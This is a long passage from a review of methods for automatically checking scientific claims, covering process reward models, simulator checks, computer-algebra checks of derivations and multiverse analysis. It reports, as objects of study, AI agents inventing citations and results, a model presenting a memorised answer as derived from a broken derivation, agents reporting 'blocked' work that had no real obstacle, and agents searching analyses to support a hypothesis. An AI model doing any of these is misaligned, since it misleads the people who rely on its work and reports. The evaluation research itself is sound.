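Later papers have tested related ideas, though not rbio1 itself. Results from Fawkes and colleagues suggest that GEARS is fairly easy to beat, although they scored the size of the predicted changes and not yes-or-no answers. They also trained a language model with rewards, but used measured data as the oracle. Their model edits the list of related genes, a program averages the measured effects of those genes, and the reward depends on how closely the average matches the real experiment. This method equalled the best existing model and also improved the language model's answers on PerturbQA, for which it had not been trained. Its drawback is that it needs experimental data, and rbio1 is meant to reduce that need.

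Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models for *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* and found that reinforcement learning usually improved results on unfamiliar biology, by about 5 percentage points on a DNA task. This supports the general approach behind rbio1, but their rewards measured success at the task, so the study doesn't show what happens when the reward is often wrong.

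### Sci-PRM: judging each step

A reward for the final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that in biology such reasoning could lead laboratories to pursue the wrong hypotheses. A process reward model is meant to avoid this by scoring each step. Sci-PRM, by Zhao and colleagues, is a process reward model for scientific problems that an AI system solves with code and web searches.

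The training data contain 17,818 solutions with 86,314 steps. A program first ran the tool call in each step and marked the step wrong if the call crashed, returned no search results or took longer than 300 seconds. A language model then continued the solution from each remaining step to a final answer several times, and the step counted as right if enough of these attempts reached the correct answer. Another model checked the choice of tool, its inputs and the use of its output.

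Both stages can mislabel steps. In the first, a slow but correct calculation counts as wrong. In the second, a mistake that later attempts can repair may count as right, and a correct step in solving a very hard problem may count as wrong.

Judges do much worse on steps that use tools than on ordinary reasoning steps. GPT-5-Mini had an F1 score of 0.83 on steps without tools but only 0.53 on steps with them. Sci-PRM scored 0.83 and 0.56, and Gemini 3 Flash also scored 0.56 on steps with tools. Sci-PRM was clearly better than GPT-5-Mini at telling invented citations from genuine ones. It caught 88% of the invented citations and accepted 54% of the genuine ones, while GPT-5-Mini caught 87% of the invented ones but accepted only 18% of the genuine ones.

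Sci-PRM was more useful for choosing between answers and for training. The table gives scores on three scientific benchmarks, all with Qwen3-VL-8B as the starting model.

| | BioProBench | ChemBench | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or training | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 64.2 | 64.7 | 42.1 |
| Answer with the best Sci-PRM score | 66.0 | 66.2 | 44.2 |
| Training with rewards for final answers | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
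| Training with Sci-PRM rewards | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

Choosing answers with Sci-PRM beat a simple vote by only about 2 points. The gain from training was much larger on Mol-Instructions, a set of questions about proteins and molecules, but under 1 point on BioProBench.

Sci-PRM scores a step by reading it, without running anything, although it learned partly from the results of running tools. On the protein and molecule steps described earlier, it was right 76% of the time and took 0.76 seconds, compared with 86% and 283 seconds for the model that could run the code. Its speed justifies the lower accuracy when a training run needs millions of scores, but for auditing a single report, the more accurate check is usually worth a few minutes per claim.

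### How simulator checks go wrong

If a description is translated into the wrong inputs, the simulator can give a correct result for the wrong situation. SimulRAG's format checks catch a misspelled setting but not a valid setting with the wrong value. Xu and colleagues found 165 explicit errors among about 21,000 claims. About 5% of the errors came from extracting the inputs, and about 70% came from misreading the simulator's output when correcting a claim. The 5% could be too low, because a plausible wrong input may go unnoticed.

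Translation gets harder when the checker has more decisions to make. Aitomia, a chemistry system from Dral's own group, succeeded in 99.6% of single, well-specified calculations, but in only 70.9% and 45.6% of tasks that left it more choices. One precaution is to have two systems translate the claim separately and compare their inputs before running anything. Another is to turn the inputs back into a sentence and compare that with the claim. In the fridge example, the sentence would mention a full fridge, so a reader could see the mistake if the plan described a half-empty one.

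Using an oracle outside its validity range is harder to notice, because scores on familiar cases can keep improving while scores on new ones get worse. In a test by Fesser and colleagues, more training on a DNA task raised a language model's accuracy on familiar biological pathways from about 68% to 90%. On unfamiliar pathways, accuracy peaked at about 73% early in training and then fell back to 68%. Learned surrogates have the same weakness. *VCWorld*, a paper on simulating cells, attributes the limited range of existing cell models to the quality and coverage of their data and to differences between batches of experiments.

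SimulRAG uses a language model to read the handbook and judge whether a claim is in range. About a quarter of its explicit errors were mistakes in that judgment. A program can do part of this more reliably by comparing each input with the ranges in the validation data, but it can't detect a condition that the simulator has no input for, such as a fridge door left open.

Searching for a good design makes simulator errors more dangerous, because the search favours designs that the simulator makes look better than they are. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 fridge designs, each of which would really reach 8.2°C after 4 hours. The simulator's errors are independent from one design to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.25°C, so an allowance of 0.5°C covers about 95% of them. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 0.8°C below zero, so the best-looking design appears to reach only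 7.4°C and passes the check even with the allowance. An allowance of 0.5°C is suitable for one design chosen in advance, but too small for the best result of a search.

Simulators also leave things out, and a search can systematically find designs that score well because of these omissions. The fridge simulator has a single temperature for the whole fridge, so it gives the same result whether extra water bottles stand among the vaccines or at the bottom. If the bottles double the time constant to 48 hours, the simulator predicts 7.2°C after 8 hours in both cases. A search that also rewards easy loading would put all the bottles at the bottom, where they do little for the vaccines on the top shelf. Running the same simulator more carefully would not reveal this problem.

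### Independent confirmation

A second simulator helps if its errors differ from the first's. For the winning fridge design, a simulator with independent errors would return about 8.2°C on average, and the claim would no longer pass. But simulators of the same type often share their main assumptions. In one test, Yang and colleagues use six epidemic simulators that divide the population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Such simulators normally assume that people within a group mix evenly, so all six may give the same wrong answer about the effect of closing schools. For measles, their standard of truth is a different type of simulator, which follows individual people. This comparison is more independent, but it still doesn't use data from a real outbreak.

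Recalculating with a more accurate method often takes too much computation to do for every candidate, but it can be done for the few that a search selects. In chemistry, for example, a fast free-energy method can screen a thousand molecules, and a method that samples many arrangements of the atoms can then recalculate the best ten. It helps to recalculate some randomly chosen candidates too, because comparing the fast method's errors in the two groups shows how much the search has benefited from those errors. The more accurate method also has to relax the assumption that might be wrong. A fridge simulation with a separate temperature for each shelf would reveal the problem with the water bottles, but one that kept a single temperature and used smaller time steps would not.

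An experiment can reveal errors that every simulator shares, but few AI research systems include experiments in their research cycle. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that could run a research cycle without human help. Seven only reran their own computations, and one claimed external validation but had no outside check. The ninth checked its results against a validated measurement, but it predates language-model agents.

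Experimental results also need checking. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. That claim depended on correctly identifying what the robot had made, and critics later questioned some of the identifications.

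## Computer algebra for derivations

Scientific papers and engineering reports often reach a result through a derivation, a chain of equations in which each line should follow from the earlier ones. A checker can test many of these steps without data, a simulator or an experiment by using a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas. The checkers in this section mostly use SymPy, a free Python library.

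### Testing one step

Suppose a derivation contains the step

½mv² − ½mu² = ½m(v − u)(v + u)

where m is the mass of a cart and u and v are its speeds before and after a push. SymPy first parses both sides, which means turning the text into a structure it can compute with. The checker then subtracts the right side from the left and asks SymPy to simplify the difference. SymPy multiplies out the brackets, every term cancels, and the result is 0, so the step passes. If the author had written ½m(v − u)² on the right, the difference would simplify to mu(v − u). That is zero only in special cases, such as a cart that starts at rest, so the step fails.

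Parsing can go wrong without raising an error. For example, "1/2x" could mean half of x or 1 divided by 2x. SymPy also reads a capital E as the number 2.718… and a capital I as the square root of −1, while physicists use these letters for energy and electric current. Unless the checker defines these letters as variables first, it tests a different formula from the one in the report.

A test that checks whether an equation's two sides are identical would reject valid equations such as "x² + 2x + 1 = 0", which is a condition to solve, and "p = mv", which defines momentum. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that skips equations with a single symbol on one side and equations whose sides contain different variables. This avoids many false rejects, but the checker would also skip the incorrect equation "p = mv²".

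### When simplification cannot decide

Simplification can always show whether two polynomials are equal, because SymPy can multiply them out and compare the coefficients. Once formulas also contain sines, exponentials and absolute values, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a formula equals zero for all values of x, as Daniel Richardson proved in 1968. Any program will give up, run forever or make a mistake on some of these formulas.

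In practice, SymPy usually fails because it tries a collection of rewriting rules and stops when none of them makes the formula simpler. A leftover expression therefore doesn't prove that the step is wrong, and the verdict should be inconclusive until another method settles it.

The usual alternative is to choose values for the variables, compute both sides and compare the results, allowing for rounding. If the sides clearly differ at one valid point, the step is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, but it is still strong for polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in x can agree at most at 10 values of x, so a value picked at random from a million will almost certainly reveal the difference.

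A single counterexample refutes a general claim, and programs check counterexamples reliably. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) removed one condition at a time from true theorems to create 4,707 false ones. For each false theorem, a language model wrote a program that tests proposed counterexamples. One author examined 177 of the programs' verdicts and judged 173 correct. Two of the 101 counterexamples the programs had accepted were invalid.

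### The square root of x squared

The step "√(x²) = x" holds only when x is zero or positive. When x is −3, the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. Whether the step is correct therefore depends on whether the rest of the derivation restricts x to nonnegative values. A checker that only samples points can accept an invalid step because it sampled no negative values, or reject a valid one because it sampled negative values that the derivation excludes.

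| What the report says about x | Correct verdict | Samples from 0.1 to 10 | Samples from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is a length | Pass | Pass | Fail (false reject) |
| x is a velocity, which can be negative | Fail | Pass (false accept) | Fail |
| Nothing | Inconclusive | Pass | Fail |

Taking more samples between 0.1 and 10 would never reveal the error, because the two sides agree everywhere in that range. Sampling from a range that includes negative numbers can also miss it. The chance that none of five random points is negative is about 3% if they are drawn between −10 and 10, but about 95% if they are drawn between −1 and 100.

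It is better to give the algebra system the report's assumptions about x. If the checker declares x to be positive, SymPy simplifies √(x²) to x and the step passes. If it declares x to be real, SymPy returns |x|, and testing a negative value then shows that the step is wrong. If the checker declares nothing, SymPy allows x to be complex and leaves √(x²) unchanged. Elimelech and colleagues check each equation without reference to the problem and acknowledge that this can reject claims that hold under the problem's assumptions.

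Sampling can also reject a correct step because of rounding. The expressions (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal for every nonzero x, but at x = 10⁻⁸ ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Recomputing with more digits removes the disagreement, so a checker should do that before it rejects a step.

### Units, limits and conservation laws

Physicists have other ways of testing a formula, and a program can carry out most of them. Suppose a cart of mass m₁ moving at speed u hits a stationary cart of mass m₂ and bounces off without losing energy. The velocities after the collision are

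v₁ = u(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) and v₂ = 2m₁u/(m₁ + m₂)

A unit check, or dimensional analysis, tests whether both formulas give a velocity. A limiting case is a situation so simple that the answer is known without the formula. Here, if the second cart is enormously heavy, the first should bounce back at speed u and the second should stay still. Total momentum and kinetic energy should also be the same before and after the collision. The table shows the results of these checks on wrong answers.

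| Wrong answer | Units | Heavy second cart | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₂ = 2m₁u/(m₁m₂), with v₁ correct | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| v₂ = m₁u/(m₁ + m₂), with v₁ correct | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| v₁ = v₂ = m₁u/(m₁ + m₂) | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| v₁ = u and v₂ = 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The unit check catches only the first error, multiplying the masses instead of adding them. It can't detect a missing factor of 2, because numbers have no units. The third answer is correct for carts that stick together. In the last answer, the first cart passes through the second. This conserves both momentum and energy, so only the limiting case catches the error.

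These checks don't require a reference answer, but somebody has to know which quantities the process conserves and what should happen in the limit. A unit check needs the least knowledge and is the easiest to automate, but it misses the common mistake of using the wrong quantity with the right units.

Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, designed a system to address that gap. A language model writes each step in a fixed format, with an operation, its inputs and the result. A program repeats the calculation and checks the units with Pint, a Python library. A second model then judges whether each step that passes uses the right formula and variables.

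To train the second model, they made one faulty version of each of 140,000 correct steps. They swapped the formula for another, or a variable for one with the same units, such as the initial velocity for the final velocity. A program then recalculated the result, so the arithmetic and units of the faulty step were still correct. The model could learn to recognise these steps only from the context.

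On ProcessBench, which tests how well systems find mistakes in maths solutions, the second model had an average F1 score of 68.8 on its own and 74.2 when the program ran first. The best existing model in the comparison scored 73.5, so the advantage over ordinary training was small. With the program, the second model also had to score 28% fewer steps in a search for solutions. ProcessBench contains maths problems, so its scores are weak evidence about the value of checking units.

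### Checking the final answer

A judge with a reference answer can ignore the derivation and compare the final formulas. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for quantum field theory, the theory behind modern particle physics, in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*. Their benchmark, QFT-Bench, has 75 problems at graduate or early research level, each with a formula as its answer. SymPy first tests whether the model's formula equals the reference. If the test fails or can't decide, Claude Opus 5 compares the two answers, using the worked solution as a guide.

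They tested 39 models, and for most of them the judge made a large difference:

| Model | Accepted by SymPy | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.0% | 74.7% |

SymPy accepted 54 of Opus 5.5's answers, and the judge accepted another 20. Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick would look equally good by SymPy's count alone, although their final scores were 20 points apart. Liu and colleagues mention conventions and choices of gauge (a mathematical description that doesn't affect the physics) as reasons SymPy misses equivalent answers. Notation is probably another reason, since some answers contain tensors, which SymPy handles poorly.

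Every answer that SymPy doesn't accept goes to the judge, which makes all the rejections, so the final scores depend heavily on how good the judge is. On a sample of 60 responses, Opus 5 as the judge agreed with three field-theory experts on 98% of correctness verdicts, and GPT-5.6 agreed on 92%. This is good evidence for the scores as a whole, but the top models differ by only one or two problems, so a single mistake by the judge could change their order.

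Liu and colleagues count some answers as wrong even though they contain correct physics. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, once found both requested values but did not put them in the required box. In the stronger half of the models, 32% of errors were failures to follow instructions and 23% were errors in the physics itself, compared with 47% physics errors in the weaker half.

Another approach is to ask for the answer as a program. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, give the model an empty Python function with named inputs to fill in with its final formula. The grader runs this function and a reference function on the same inputs, usually five, and requires the outputs to agree to within 0.000001. The problem statement specifies the conventions. Because the grader compares outputs instead of formulas, it can accept a correct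 answer however the formula is written.

One of Woodward and colleagues' problems asks for a ratio of two quantities in d dimensions, and the answer is d/(d − 1). If a model gave only the familiar four-dimensional value, 4/3, its answer would pass a test at d = 4 but fail one at d = 3. They argue that false accepts are very unlikely, because a wrong formula would have to match the reference at every test point.

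That argument holds for outputs of ordinary size. But if the correct value were 0.00000003 at every test point, a function that always returned 0 would pass, because the permitted difference is a fixed amount. Language models also choose the test inputs, and the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake in the reference function. The method doesn't check the derivation, so it can't distinguish a formula the model derived from one it remembered.

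### Right answers from broken derivations

Liu and colleagues used Opus 5 to look for correct answers that the tested model's own derivation didn't support. These made up 7.2% of correct answers, averaged over the 39 models. The figure is rough, because Opus 5 agreed with the experts on only 73% of these verdicts. The rate was about 20% to 40% for the Llama models and close to zero for some of the strongest models.

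In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a constant c that depends on a parameter λ. One line of its derivation implies that c = 2 whatever the value of λ. After a remark about "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)", it gives

c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2

which is correct. At λ = 2 the earlier line gives 2 and the formula gives −26, so a program that compared the two lines at a single point would have found the break. The model had probably remembered the result.

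Whether this matters depends on what the judge is for. If someone only needs the formula, the answer is fine. If the same model is going to derive something that isn't in any textbook, checking the final answer isn't enough to judge how well it derives. A new result also has no reference answer, so the judge can only check the steps.

The longer a correct derivation is, the more likely a step-by-step check is to flag it wrongly. If a checker rejects 1% of correct steps, independently, it will wrongly flag about 8% of correct 8-step derivations and 26% of correct 30-step ones. A failed step is therefore a reason to look at that line, but a weak reason to reject the whole derivation.

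### Step-by-step graders

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used step checks to choose between solutions to problems from TPBench. This is a set of 57 theoretical-physics problems whose final answers are graded by running them as Python functions, as Woodward and colleagues do. A model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a program grouped those whose functions gave the same outputs. For one solution from each group, an AI agent wrote a SymPy script for each calculation it could test and compared the script's output with the solution. Solutions had about 8 steps on average, and the agent ran scripts for 83% of them.

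The table shows how many problems Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at the two hardest levels.

| How the system chose an answer | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average) | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| The model graded solutions by reading them | 10 | 3 |
| Most common of 50 answers | 11 | 4 |
| SymPy-using grader | 10 | 6 |
| At least one of 50 correct | 12 | 7 |

The last row shows the most problems that any method choosing from the 50 solutions could solve. At level 5, the grader that used SymPy came within one problem of that limit, while grading by reading did no better than a single attempt. However, the SymPy grader solved only two more problems than the simple vote at level 5, and one fewer at level 4. The weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash gained more from the SymPy grader at level 4, solving 8 problems compared with 5 by the vote. On 20 competition maths problems, Gemini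 2.5 Pro solved 16 with either method.

Some of the gain may come from the agent rereading each step rather than from SymPy, and Gao and colleagues did not test the two effects separately. The scripts did find errors that would be hard to see by reading. In a cosmology problem, for example, the agent recomputed an integral and found that the solution was off by a factor of σ, a measure of a distribution's spread.

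SymPy worked well for ordinary algebra, derivatives and integrals, and partly for limits and approximations. It could not check general tensor calculations, which Einstein's theory of gravity needs, or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The grader treated these inconclusive results as failures and marked solutions down for such steps even when they were correct. This penalises the most advanced solutions. The grader should have lowered its coverage instead.

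### Checking while the model writes

Elimelech and colleagues avoid that mistake with a checker that runs while the model is still writing. A program finds each completed equation and evaluates both sides at sampled points, which takes about 25 milliseconds. It reports that the equation holds, that it fails, that the program can't evaluate it, or that time ran out. The program interrupts the model only when an equation fails. It then deletes anything the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short note, for example that the left side is −0.193147 and the right side is 0.140186. The model continues from there, with at most three such corrections per question.

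Three open models attempted 2,700 problems in symbolic maths, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma 4 12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Answers became 6% to 7% longer. Almost all the improvement came from answers in which the checker had flagged something.

However, the checker found a failed equation in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Correcting those answers produced a right answer in 21% to 51% of cases. Wrong answers with no failed equation may contain a misread question, a poor strategy or an error in the prose.

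The checker also flagged many answers that were right. More than half of Qwen3-30B's uncorrected answers contained a failed equation, but only 38% of all its uncorrected answers were wrong, so at least 15 in every 100 were flagged and still correct. Some of these flags were probably false rejects, and others marked real slips that the model later repaired. An unnecessary correction in the middle of a solution does little harm, but a judge that failed every flagged answer would reject many correct ones.

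### An agent that did worse with checks

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes an agent that split maths problems into parts, solved each part, checked it with SymPy and combined the results. The agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same language model without the agent solved all 20 every time.

Yin attributes the losses mainly to the way the language model split the problems. The SymPy checks had passed all 42 of their own tests, but they could only check the parts they received, some of which were wrong. Elimelech and colleagues may have seen gains because their model solved problems in its usual way unless a check failed. Yin's test could not show any benefit because the unaided model had no room to improve on the 20 problems, and it covered only one family of models. The result is evidence against this agent's design more than against checking in general.

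Yin argues that the checks were still useful for catching reporting errors. In a quadratic problem, they caught a wrong expression (16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4), which the agent then corrected. They also caught a final answer that no longer matched the parts it was based on. Yin presents this benefit as a hypothesis because the paper does not measure how many errors the checks caught or how many false alarms they raised.

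The right kind of check could also find missing answers. Suppose an author solves x² = 2x by dividing both sides by x and gets x = 2. Substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution, but the author has missed x = 0. To catch this, a checker has to solve the equation itself and compare its solutions, {0, 2}, with the author's. In one of Yin's problems, the agent gave 2 when the answer was 0 and 2, and that answer passed the substitution check.

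This difference is central to Yin's Verification Autonomy Levels, a scale from L0 to L5 for what a check can guarantee. At L0 the only support for an answer is the model's own claim. At L1 a program applies a rule taken from the problem's text. At L2 an independent source confirms each proposed answer, and at L3 the check also shows that no answer is missing. L4 extends this to a whole field, as a proof checker does, and L5, which is impossible, would cover every claim. Sampling more points makes an L2 check more reliable but doesn't make it an L3 check.

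### What algebra cannot see

Computer algebra tests whether one step of a derivation follows from another, so it doesn't catch a wrong starting equation if the later steps are correct. In a problem from QFT-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna had to count the lines in diagrams of particle interactions where one vector particle (a particle similar to a photon) joins at each vertex. An internal line connects two vertices and an external line touches only one, so 2I + E = V, where I and E are the numbers of internal and external vector-particle lines and V is the number of vertices. The model wrote I + E = V instead and derived its final formula from that equation by correct algebra.

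Checking a special case would have revealed the mistake. In one of the simplest diagrams, a particle emits a vector particle and absorbs it again, which gives one internal vector line, no external ones and two vertices. The correct rule gives 2 = 2, and the model's rule gives 1 = 2. But someone has to think of the diagram, because the algebra system doesn't generate such test cases on its own.

Approximations cause both false rejections and false acceptances. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum replaces sin θ with θ, the angle of the swing. An equality test always rejects this step, although the two differ by only about 0.1% at 5°. If the checker accepts the approximation, the whole derivation passes even for a pendulum that swings out to 60°, because the other steps are exact. At that angle θ is 21% larger than sin θ, and the real period is about 7% longer than the formula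 gives. The checker needs the range of angles and the largest error acceptable in the report, much as a simulator check needs a validity range.

Physicists use different conventions for things such as the sign or normalisation of a quantity, so two correct derivations can end in formulas that fail SymPy's equality check. A mismatch in convention can also be a real error. In another QFT-Bench problem, Kimi K3 derived the correct expression for a charge, then multiplied it by a constant to match the normalisation that textbooks prefer. The rescaling would have been valid algebra if the model had also renamed the quantity, but the problem had fixed a different normalisation, so the answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues reduced such cases by testing draft problems on a model and adding any assumptions, notation or conventions that turned out to be missing.

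### Formal proofs in physics

A proof checker such as Lean removes the uncertainty left by sampling, because an accepted proof covers every value of the variables, not just the few that were sampled. Lean would accept a proof that √(x²) = x for x ≥ 0, but it would not accept one for every real x, because the identity is false when x is negative.

Lean has been used much more for mathematics than for physics. Woodward and colleagues mention Ax-Prover, a system in which AI agents write Lean proofs, and its benchmark of theorems from quantum physics. They consider formalisation promising but still in development. Liu and colleagues note that problems in theoretical physics are less formally specified than those in mathematics, and that a result may also have to agree with established theory and with experiments. So for most derivations in a physics report, a judge can at best hope to prove individual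 mathematical steps in Lean.

Someone also has to translate the claim into Lean, and the proof doesn't show that the translation is correct. Yin makes this point about Safe, a system that checks each reasoning step in Lean but relies on a language model to write the statements to be proved. In the cart example, Lean could prove that the two velocity formulas follow from the conservation of momentum and kinetic energy, provided that the collision changes the first cart's velocity. The proof would still be valid if the real carts had sticky bumpers and lost kinetic energy in the collision, but the formulas would be wrong for them.

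## Claims that no program can settle

Once every available check has run, some of a report's claims still have neither a pass nor a fail. Claims escape checking for four reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The report on the blood-pressure trial could easily contain all four:

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are missing | Patients who left early did as well as the others | Their final readings, if anyone took them |
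| The check costs too much | The laboratory made no mistakes with the blood samples | Testing every stored sample again |
| No oracle exists yet | The benefit lasts for five years | Five years of follow-up |
| The claim is a matter of judgment | The effect is clinically meaningful | Doctors' opinions, or a threshold fixed in advance |

Better tools mostly reduce the time and effort that checking takes. MechEvalAgent, for example, audited research faster than people. Tools help with missing data only when the data exist and the checker failed to find or load them. That may be common, since most of the "blocked" runs that *RECLAIM* re-examined had no real obstacle. Software cannot recover a measurement that nobody took or shorten a five-year follow-up.

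It takes judgment to decide whether the method suits the question, whether the author has named the right cause, whether the result matters and whether it is new, but a program can check part of each. A literature search can refute a claim of novelty by finding the same result in an older paper, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a paper. Only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined reported any way of checking novelty.

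### Kosmos: facts and interpretations

A study of Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, gives a rough idea of how much less reliable interpretations are than calculations. Given a dataset and a research objective, Kosmos writes reports in which each statement cites a paper or the code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to label each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

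The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The interval for interpretations is very wide, and statements from the same report are not independent, so the true uncertainty is even larger. The developer, Edison Scientific, ran the study and chose the reports, which it describes as representative. Scientists could at first answer "unsure", and if the statement was unclear, the developer clarified it or added information and asked again for a definite answer. A reader of the original report would not have had that help.

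The developer attributes the low score for interpretations to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether an analysis was worth doing. Kosmos sometimes invents its own measures, which are often statistically sound but hard to interpret, and a reproducible statement about such a measure can still be useless. Mitchener and colleagues conclude that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

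### An independent test in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and patients respond to radiation. They compared each result with a null model, which shows what chance alone would produce. If Kosmos proposed that a certain gene predicted a response, they measured how well thousands of randomly chosen genes predicted it.

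| Hypothesis | Result | Random genes that did as well | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts the response of another group of genes | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation switches on a group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | Ranked patients' risk better than chance (0.613, where 0.5 is guessing), with a hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7% for the ranking, 37% for the hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

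The second hypothesis also named another gene, OGT, whose correlation of 0.23 was no better than that of 34% of random genes.

Four cell lines are too few to refute the first hypothesis. They can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. The data don't support the hypothesis, but in this report's terms the verdict is inconclusive.

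The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. The null model is a fair test of a gene chosen in advance, but Kosmos proposed CDO1 after analysing the same dataset. If it had searched all of the roughly 20,000 human genes for strong correlations, about 78 would have done as well as CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would provide a better test.

The method is still useful because it turns a claim such as "this gene is a promising predictor" into a question a program can answer. The recommended steps are to restate each claim so that evidence could refute it, choose a test, build a null model and set thresholds for "supported", "refuted" and "inconclusive". A scientist has to choose the null model. One based on random genes may be too easy to beat, since genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together.

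### Competent analysts disagree

Two analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave one brain-imaging dataset to 70 teams, who tested the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their conclusions varied considerably.

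Such studies take months or years to organise, but AI agents can repeat them with little effort. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models and three datasets, including the red card data. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so differences in the results could not come from answering different questions. The agents chose everything else, such as how to clean the data and which variables to adjust for.

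A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods. It approved 3,303 runs (67%), but the approved runs still disagreed. In one task, on whether people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their political identity and their policy views, some estimates were positive and others negative.

The instructions also affected the conclusions. Some agents were told the hypothesis was implausible, and others were openly encouraged to try many analyses until one supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs that had been encouraged to search and 21% of the sceptical runs. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

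The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, may not have been neutral, because it was also one of the four analysts and had the fewest runs rejected (18%, against 26% to 48% for the others). It may have been the best analyst, but the study can't rule out that it favoured its own kind of work.

Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposite prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The results may differ because of how strongly the prompts expressed the belief, or because some questions leave more room for prior beliefs to affect the conclusion. Agents can disagree even without such prompts. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that estimates varied between runs with identical settings, though it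 tested only one task on one dataset.

A judge that re-analyses the data once therefore gets one result out of many defensible ones.

### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis deals with this by repeating the analysis under every defensible combination of choices. Suppose that 12 patients in the blood-pressure trial have no final reading. The analyst could leave them out, use their last available reading or estimate the missing values from other patients. The analyst could also choose whether to adjust for starting blood pressure, and whether to use each patient's last reading or the average of the last two. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses.

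Before running the analyses, the checker can replace "the result does not depend on how the analyst handled the data" with a narrower claim that a program can check, for example that all 12 estimates are above 3 mmHg. If the claim fails, a specification curve can help show why. It plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one underneath, so a reader can see patterns such as whether all the low estimates leave out the 12 patients.

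The choices have to be different ways of answering the same question. Whether to include the 31 patients excluded for non-adherence doesn't belong in this list, because the analyses with and without them estimate different effects. Mixing the two effects in one multiverse would make the result look less stable than it is.

The share of analyses that support a claim is also not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the effect is significant with two of the three ways of handling missing readings, whatever the other choices. Then 8 of the 12 analyses (67%) support the claim. If someone adds a fourth way that is almost the same as the unfavourable one, the share drops to 8 of 16 (50%), although nothing about the drug has changed.

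Someone still has to decide which choices are defensible, and they may be tempted to do so after seeing the results. The system in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) lists the choices behind a published paper and screens them for validity before it calculates any estimate. The checker therefore cannot drop an option because of its result, but the list may still be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study did not fit the study's fixed list of choices, and one such decision changed the conclusion.

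Agents can also look for choices that a paper does not mention. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 human teams in the red-card study and let them fill in the rest. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices made little difference in that case. A wide spread would have meant that the paper left out something important.

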